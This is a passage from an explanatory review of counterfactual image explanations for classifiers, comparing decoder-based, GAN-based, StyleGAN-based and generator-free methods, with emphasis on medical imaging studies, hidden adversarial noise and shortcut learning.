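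An ordinary classifier has no inverse, so a decoder $G$ has to turn $z_k$ into an image. The decoder's training losses include one that compares the classifier's output on the generated image with the planned output, one that does the same for the features, and an adversarial loss, as in a GAN, that makes the images look real. The features at the end of the classifier lack fine detail, so the decoder also receives the original image's features from earlier layers. It edits these earlier features only in regions that a heat map marks as important for either class.

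The decoder is therefore an image prior, trained on real pictures. Many images share nearly the same features, and the adversarial loss pushes the decoder towards the ones that look typical. If a smile classifier's features contain no information about make-up, computing the counterfactual in feature space cannot prevent the decoder from adding make-up along with the smile.

An ablation on CelebA-HQ shows that the flip rate depends heavily on the decoder's design. The task was to open or close the mouth, and every version used the same planned features. The flip rate was 3 percent when the decoder passed the original detail through unedited, 78 percent when it edited the detail everywhere, and 94 percent when it edited the detail only in the marked regions.

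### Hidden noise again

When the decoder was trained with an ordinary penalty on pixel distance, it produced pictures that still looked like the original but contained invisible noise. The remedy was a *triangulation loss*, which encourages a picture's distances from the original and from real images of the target class to have roughly the same ratio in pixels as in features. On Fashion-MNIST, however, removing this loss hardly changed the scores.

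Another check for hidden noise blurs the finished picture and classifies it again. In the comparison below, PGD is a standard adversarial attack and C3LT a method that transforms the codes of a pretrained generator. The Mirror-CFE rows refer to the first picture in the sequence that flips the classifier:

| Images and method | Flip rate | Flip rate after blurring | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 100% | 74% | 15.6 |
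| MNIST, C3LT | 100% | 79% | 9.0 |
| MNIST, Mirror-CFE | 100% | 99% | 3.3 |
| Blood cells, PGD | 99% | 99% | 147.6 |
| Blood cells, C3LT | 99% | 99% | 96.0 |
| Blood cells, Mirror-CFE | 99% | 99% | 86.0 |
| CelebA-HQ, C3LT | 100% | 81% | 35.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, Mirror-CFE | 94% | 87% | 8.8 |

On digits and faces, Mirror-CFE's edits survive blurring better than C3LT's. The blurring test is useless on blood cells, because even the noise from a deliberate attack survives it. The paper describes its first blood-cell example as adversarial, along with two of its three first clothing examples. Clear changes appear further along the sequence, towards $k = 1$. These later pictures are easier to read, but they show more change than was needed to alter the classifier's answer.

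*Looking in the mirror* also reports a faithfulness score, but only for Mirror-CFE, since the other methods have no planned features to compare with. The classifier's confidence in the finished pictures differed from the planned confidence by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average, which shows that the decoder follows the plan. However, the decoder is trained to produce this agreement, and hidden noise could produce it just as well as a visible change. Make-up that the classifier ignores would not affect the score.

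The sequences can still suggest what to test. In one, the classifier had misclassified a Fashion-MNIST coat as a shirt, and the edit towards "coat" removed the coat's checked pattern. Many shirts in that dataset have checks, so the classifier may well have learned to use them, but a decoder trained on the same pictures could also have learned that coats are usually plain. Adding checks to plain coats, without using the decoder, would show whether the classifier classifies them as shirts.

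## Medical images: generators, experts and a method without a generator

A misleading counterfactual image can do more harm in medicine than in a set of portraits, because a doctor may act on the classifier's output. Medical image classifiers are also known to use shortcuts, as *RoentMod* (2025) describes. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by placing a tube in the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube, and a classifier may learn to detect only the tube. A generator trained on the same X-rays can learn that tubes and collapsed lungs go together, and may then add both when it edits an image. A radiologist who sees a collapsed lung in the edited image will probably conclude that the classifier recognises the disease, even if it detects only the tube. A scanner mark that appears mainly on images of sick patients could mislead in the same way.

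But doctors also particularly need visible edits, because some medical classifiers predict things that no doctor can see in the image, such as a blood value from a photograph of the eye. Nobody knows in advance what a faithful edit should change in such a photograph, and an edit made of invisible noise would not help anyone find out.

### Two radiologists and 240 chest X-rays

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, use a simple autoencoder, trained without the classifier. The encoder $E$ turns an X-ray into a code $z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns codes back into images. The method computes the gradient of the classifier $f$ once and moves the code along it by varying amounts $\lambda$:

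$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

The resulting images form a short looping video in which the suspected disease shrinks. For small $\lambda$, the image changes by about $\lambda JJ^\top\nabla_x f$, as in diffeomorphic counterfactuals, so the decoder acts as the prior.

The size of the code determines how strong this prior is. When Cohen and colleagues explained predictions of an enlarged heart, large codes produced scattered spots near the heart that did not clearly change its size. Smaller codes changed the heart's size, but with very small ones the ribs disappeared from the images. The team chose a code of 4,608 numbers, about a tenth of the number of pixels.

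This prior also evidently leaves out features that the classifiers respond to, so the autoencoder's edits are unlikely to show them. Passing an X-ray through the autoencoder without any edit lowered the classifiers' outputs by an average of 0.12 for images with the condition and 0.04 for images without it. One classifier's average output for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining changes depend on the classifier. Cohen and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the resulting maps of where the image changed with the original map. These maps lost their resemblance to the original faster than those from three gradient-based heat-map methods. They also used one autoencoder to explain two classifiers. The edits for one classifier changed mainly the right side of the heart, while those for the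 other changed both sides. Both tests concern where the image changes, so they would not reveal an unnecessary change in the right place.

The reader study tested whether the videos help radiologists recognise wrong predictions. Two radiologists, one of them apparently a co-author, had 2 and 12 years of experience. They rated 240 X-rays for which a classifier had predicted one of six conditions, 40 for each condition. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three ordinary heat maps and once with the video and a map of the changes. Each time they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) gives separate results for the two conditions that benefited most. The table shows the change in confidence from the heat maps to the videos:

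| Predictions | When the classifier was right | When the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All six conditions | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

The overall increase in confidence was statistically significant for correct predictions (p = 0.01) but not for wrong ones (p = 0.57). The videos could still have raised confidence in wrong predictions just as much as in correct ones, because the 95 percent confidence interval for wrong predictions runs from about −0.09 to 0.17 if we treat the 240 ratings in each group as independent. The results therefore do not show that the videos help radiologists tell right from wrong predictions. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for false positives and warn of overconfidence, though they add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

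Individual cases were more informative than the averages. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the video showed this by shrinking the port. One radiologist suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung just because there was a chest tube. The heat maps fit this suspicion, since their overlap with the area experts had marked was at most 3 percent for this condition, but the images may also have been too small to show the edge of a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube from some of these X-rays and classifying them again would test the suspicion directly.

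### GANterfactual and readers without medical training

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) designed *GANterfactual* to produce edits that patients could understand. They started from CycleGAN, which trains two generators together. Here, one turns X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of lungs with pneumonia, and the other does the reverse. Applying both in succession has to restore the original X-ray, which discourages unnecessary changes. Two further networks compare the results with real X-rays of each class.

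A plain CycleGAN learns the difference between the classes without using the classifier. Mertes and colleagues point out that the classifier may use only some of the features that define a class, so the CycleGAN's edits do not explain its decisions. They therefore added a loss that penalises edited images the classifier doesn't assign to the target class with full confidence. With this loss, the edits changed the classifier's prediction for 94.68 percent of 2,972 test images, up from 37.75 percent.

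The added loss makes the edits flip the classifier's prediction but doesn't remove the problem that Mertes and colleagues identified. The generators must still produce images that look like real examples of the target class, so training favors drawing all the usual signs of pneumonia, including those the classifier ignores. The loss also rewards any change that flips the prediction, which could include faint noise.

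Mertes and colleagues tested the edits on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map, and predicted the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays, half of which it got wrong. The group with counterfactual images predicted the answers better than either heat-map group, by about one and a half standard deviations.

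However, the direction of the edit in the counterfactual images almost revealed the classifier's answer, so participants could predict it without understanding what the classifier uses. If the edit clears a cloudy lung, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia", and the reverse edit means it predicted "healthy".

The participants' written answers are better evidence. People who had seen counterfactual images more often named cloudiness of the lungs as the deciding feature, while the others often mentioned organs or regions. But when Mertes and colleagues scored these answers, they assumed that the classifier uses cloudiness, because cloudiness defined the labels in its training data. If the classifier had used a shortcut instead, they would have counted a wrong explanation as correct.

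Mertes and colleagues caution that the edits exaggerate the changes, which suits lay people but may not suit experts. Training towards a probability just past 50 percent instead of full confidence should give smaller edits, though they had not tested this thoroughly.

### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

A separately trained generator may fail to reproduce the details on which a medical classifier depends. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx to prevent this. The method adapts the GAN StyleGAN2, which has thousands of internal settings, called style coordinates, that often control one visible property each. During training, the classifier $C$ stays fixed and influences the generator in two ways:

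1. An encoder turns a real image $x$ into a code.
2. StylEx adds the classifier's output $C(x)$ to this code. The style coordinates are calculated from both, so some of them can come to represent what the classifier responds to.
3. The generator produces a copy $x'$ of the image.
4. The classifier evaluates the copy, and training penalises any difference between $C(x')$ and $C(x)$.

In the medical version, the encoder and generator minimise

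$$L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(C(x),\,C(x')\big),$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ rewards realistic images, $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises visible differences from the original, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. The last term addresses the loss of information that Cohen and colleagues found in their autoencoder, which had no such term.

*Explaining in Style* compares StylEx with a version trained without the classifier by changing up to ten of the most influential coordinates. For a classifier that detects swelling in the retina, these changes flipped the classification of 100 percent of images with StylEx and 0 percent with the other version, which produced only retinas that were classified as healthy. For diseased leaves, the flip rates were 91.2 and 58.2 percent. For the apparent gender of faces, they were almost equal, at 83.2 and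 82.7 percent, probably because any good face generator already reproduces the relevant features.

Including the classifier in training therefore reduces omissions, particularly when the relevant features are small, but does less to prevent additions. If eyeliner and long lashes usually appear together in the training images, one coordinate may control both, even if only the eyeliner affects the classifier. A generator could also keep the classifier's output unchanged by including faint noise in the copy, because the last term doesn't require the relevant features to be visible.

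### Expert panels for eight classifiers

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers at Google. Three used photographs of the retina, three used photographs of the front of the eye, and two used chest X-rays. The datasets ranged from about 119,000 to 283,000 images.

For each classifier, they raised and lowered the style coordinates by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. They kept coordinates that often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 and did so in a consistent direction. They adjusted the cut-off by hand to leave about ten per classifier. A panel then studied animations of the changes. It included an ophthalmologist for the eye images, a radiologist for the X-rays, social scientists and machine learning engineers. Some of its conclusions were as follows:

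| Prediction | Change that raises the prediction | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens and a dimmer red reflection | Known signs of cataract |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign of heart disease |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Sicker patients more often have X-rays taken in bed with portable machines |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Make-up and low haemoglobin are both associated with sex and age |
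| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | The clinics refer the sickest patients elsewhere |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a sign of a gland disease that is more common in diabetics |

The study shows that a strong prior can make visible changes easier to recognise. People probably would not have recognised eyeliner in pixel noise, and a heat map would only have marked the eyelid. The known signs also serve as a check, because a method that missed them would deserve little trust.

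The findings about eyeliner and exposure are still hypotheses. Lang and colleagues support the eyeliner interpretation by showing that the same coordinate also raised the classifier's prediction that the person was female. But both effects come from the same edited pictures, so the coordinate may also change something else. Photographing people with and without eyeliner would test the interpretation without a generator, much as the ACE experiment did with a frown. The exposure finding needs clarification because the paper's results section describes overexposed, darker images, while its abstract refers to underexposure.

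Experts can also find a reason for almost any result. The medical experts first expected a thicker ring around the cornea to go with worse blood sugar, because both become more common with age. When they learned that the classifier associated a thicker ring with better blood sugar, they proposed that the sickest older patients had left the programme. Lang and colleagues checked the data and found support for this explanation, but most of the other interpretations had no comparable check.

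Before the panel saw any changes, Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048 of the 5,952 coordinates because these tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. For lack of time, one expert in each field then chose which of the remaining changes the panel would discuss, partly by whether they looked physiologically plausible. This selection is a further prior, and it works against finding faults, because an implausible change that strongly affects the classifier could be the best evidence of a shortcut. Eyeliner and exposure were selected, but the published discussion doesn't show how many less plausible features were left out.

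Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't establish causes, that large changes can look unrealistic, and that the experts couldn't explain some of the changes. Two of the classifiers, for smoking and high blood sugar, performed well below their standard for inclusion. Training each generator took eight days on four specialised chips, and training works best with standardised images. Lang and colleagues recommend the approach for studying models and datasets, not for explaining individual predictions to doctors.

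Agreement among experts would not show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier either. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* describes DiffChest, a diffusion-based method for chest X-rays. Readers agreed closely on which treatment-related confounders its explanations showed, with a kappa of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can read the pictures reliably. But if a generator always drew a tube with a collapsed lung, readers would agree about the tube whether or not the classifier used it.

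### A counterfactual without a generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by using no generator, because they object to explaining one black box with another. They look for an edit that would change a classifier's label from "healthy" to "diseased", and take the material for it from real images that the classifier already labels "diseased".

A tool called ReX first analyses these reference images. It divides an image into four parts, covers different combinations of them, usually with black, and records which combinations leave the classification unchanged. It then divides the important parts further and repeats the process from other random divisions. This produces a small set of pixels that is *sufficient*, meaning the model still classifies the image as "diseased" when everything else is covered. ReX can also look for a *complete* set, which is usually larger. Covering a complete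 set in the original image changes the classification, so its pixels are necessary as well as sufficient.

To edit a healthy image, the method then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the reference image with the smallest pixel distance from the healthy one.
2. List the distinct pixel values in its sufficient or complete set, in order of size.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position where the set was centred in the reference image. A clinician can choose a different position.
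4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the closest value on the list, and run the classifier again.
5. Continue until the answer changes. If the image gets too far from the original first, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the outline of the successful patch.

Suppose the list contains the brightness values 0.7 and 0.8, and a pixel in the rectangle has the value 0.3. The pixel's value gradually rises towards 0.7. If all pixels in the rectangle are similarly dark, the rectangle becomes a brighter patch in otherwise unchanged tissue.

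Anyone can trace each change to a particular reference image, and the method needs no training beyond that of the classifier. If a classifier relied on a scanner mark in one corner, the sufficient pixels would probably lie in that corner. The edit would then change the corner without adding a realistic tumour that distracts from it. A clinician could also place the rectangle on a structure that should not matter and see whether the classifier's output changes.

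### Results against two generators

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scan slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled healthy, correctly or not. They compared it with GANterfactual and with MoPaDi, a diffusion autoencoder. They counted an edit as successful only if it changed the classifier's label and stayed within a given distance of the original.

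With complete sets, the method succeeded on 85 percent of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67 percent of the skin images within 0.48. It did better than both generators at tight limits. At looser limits on the skin images, both generators succeeded more often but made much larger changes. Some of MoPaDi's edits looked like a completely different sample. On the brain scans, all of GANterfactual's edits exceeded even the loosest limit on ordinary pixel distance.

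GANterfactual also produced very similar pictures from different originals. Kelly and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of images before and after editing. Their own method left the distribution of distances almost unchanged, while GANterfactual's outputs were much closer to each other than the originals. They conclude that GANterfactual had learned to turn every input into nearly the same "diseased" image. Such an image does little to explain why the classifier called a particular scan healthy. MoPaDi showed a similar tendency on the skin images, but its edited brain scans differed more from each other than the originals did.

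This comparison may not show the generators at their best. Kelly and colleagues trained both with default settings on small datasets, with 110 patients for the brain scans and 1,250 images for the skin lesions. GANterfactual's original experiment used more than 10,000 training images. CycleGAN's requirement to restore the original should also discourage nearly identical outputs, so the fact that they occurred suggests that training partly failed. But small datasets are common in medicine, and a method that fails on them is of limited use there.

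The distance limit also favours a method that stops as soon as the classifier's decision flips. GANterfactual continues until the classifier is fully confident, because Mertes and colleagues wanted changes that lay people would notice. So part of its greater distance comes from that choice, not from using a generator.

### Is the closer edit more faithful?

Being close to the original does not make an edit faithful. Adversarial examples are closer than any of the edits in this comparison, and an ordinary pixel attack, which Kelly and colleagues did not include, would probably have ranked first.

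Their patches could be adversarial, although the search can vary only the size of the rectangle and how far its pixels move, so it can't tune each pixel to the classifier's weights. The search tries many patches and stops at the first that changes the classifier's prediction, and a classifier may respond unpredictably to a rectangle unlike anything in its training data. The smoothing step removes some of the hard edges, but the published algorithm applies it after the last check, so the smoothed image may no longer change the prediction.

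The patch is also less closely linked to the classifier's evidence than it seems. ReX identifies pixels that, in their original arrangement, are sufficient for the classification when the rest of the reference image is covered. The method keeps the values of those pixels but not their arrangement. A brighter patch could still be a faithful edit if the classifier recognises tumours by their brightness. If it relies on shape or texture instead, the patch omits the relevant features, and any flip must have another cause. A useful control would be to fill the same rectangles with values from healthy images. If these patches flipped the classifier equally often, the values from ReX would add nothing.

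The reference images are also a prior. They determine which values an edit can use and, unless a clinician intervenes, where the edit goes. If all the diseased reference images came from one scanner, the patch would take on that scanner's typical brightness. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a varied set of references. This prior is easier to inspect than a generator, but it can still omit features that the classifier uses. A small patch also can't show a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as the difference in colour between hospitals in Camelyon17.

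The experiments don't include a classifier with a planted shortcut, so they can't show whether the patches mark the right feature more often than a generator does. Kelly and colleagues leave evaluation of the images by clinicians to future work. A slightly brighter patch would be less likely to mislead a radiologist than a generated tumour, but the radiologist might not be able to say what the patch means.
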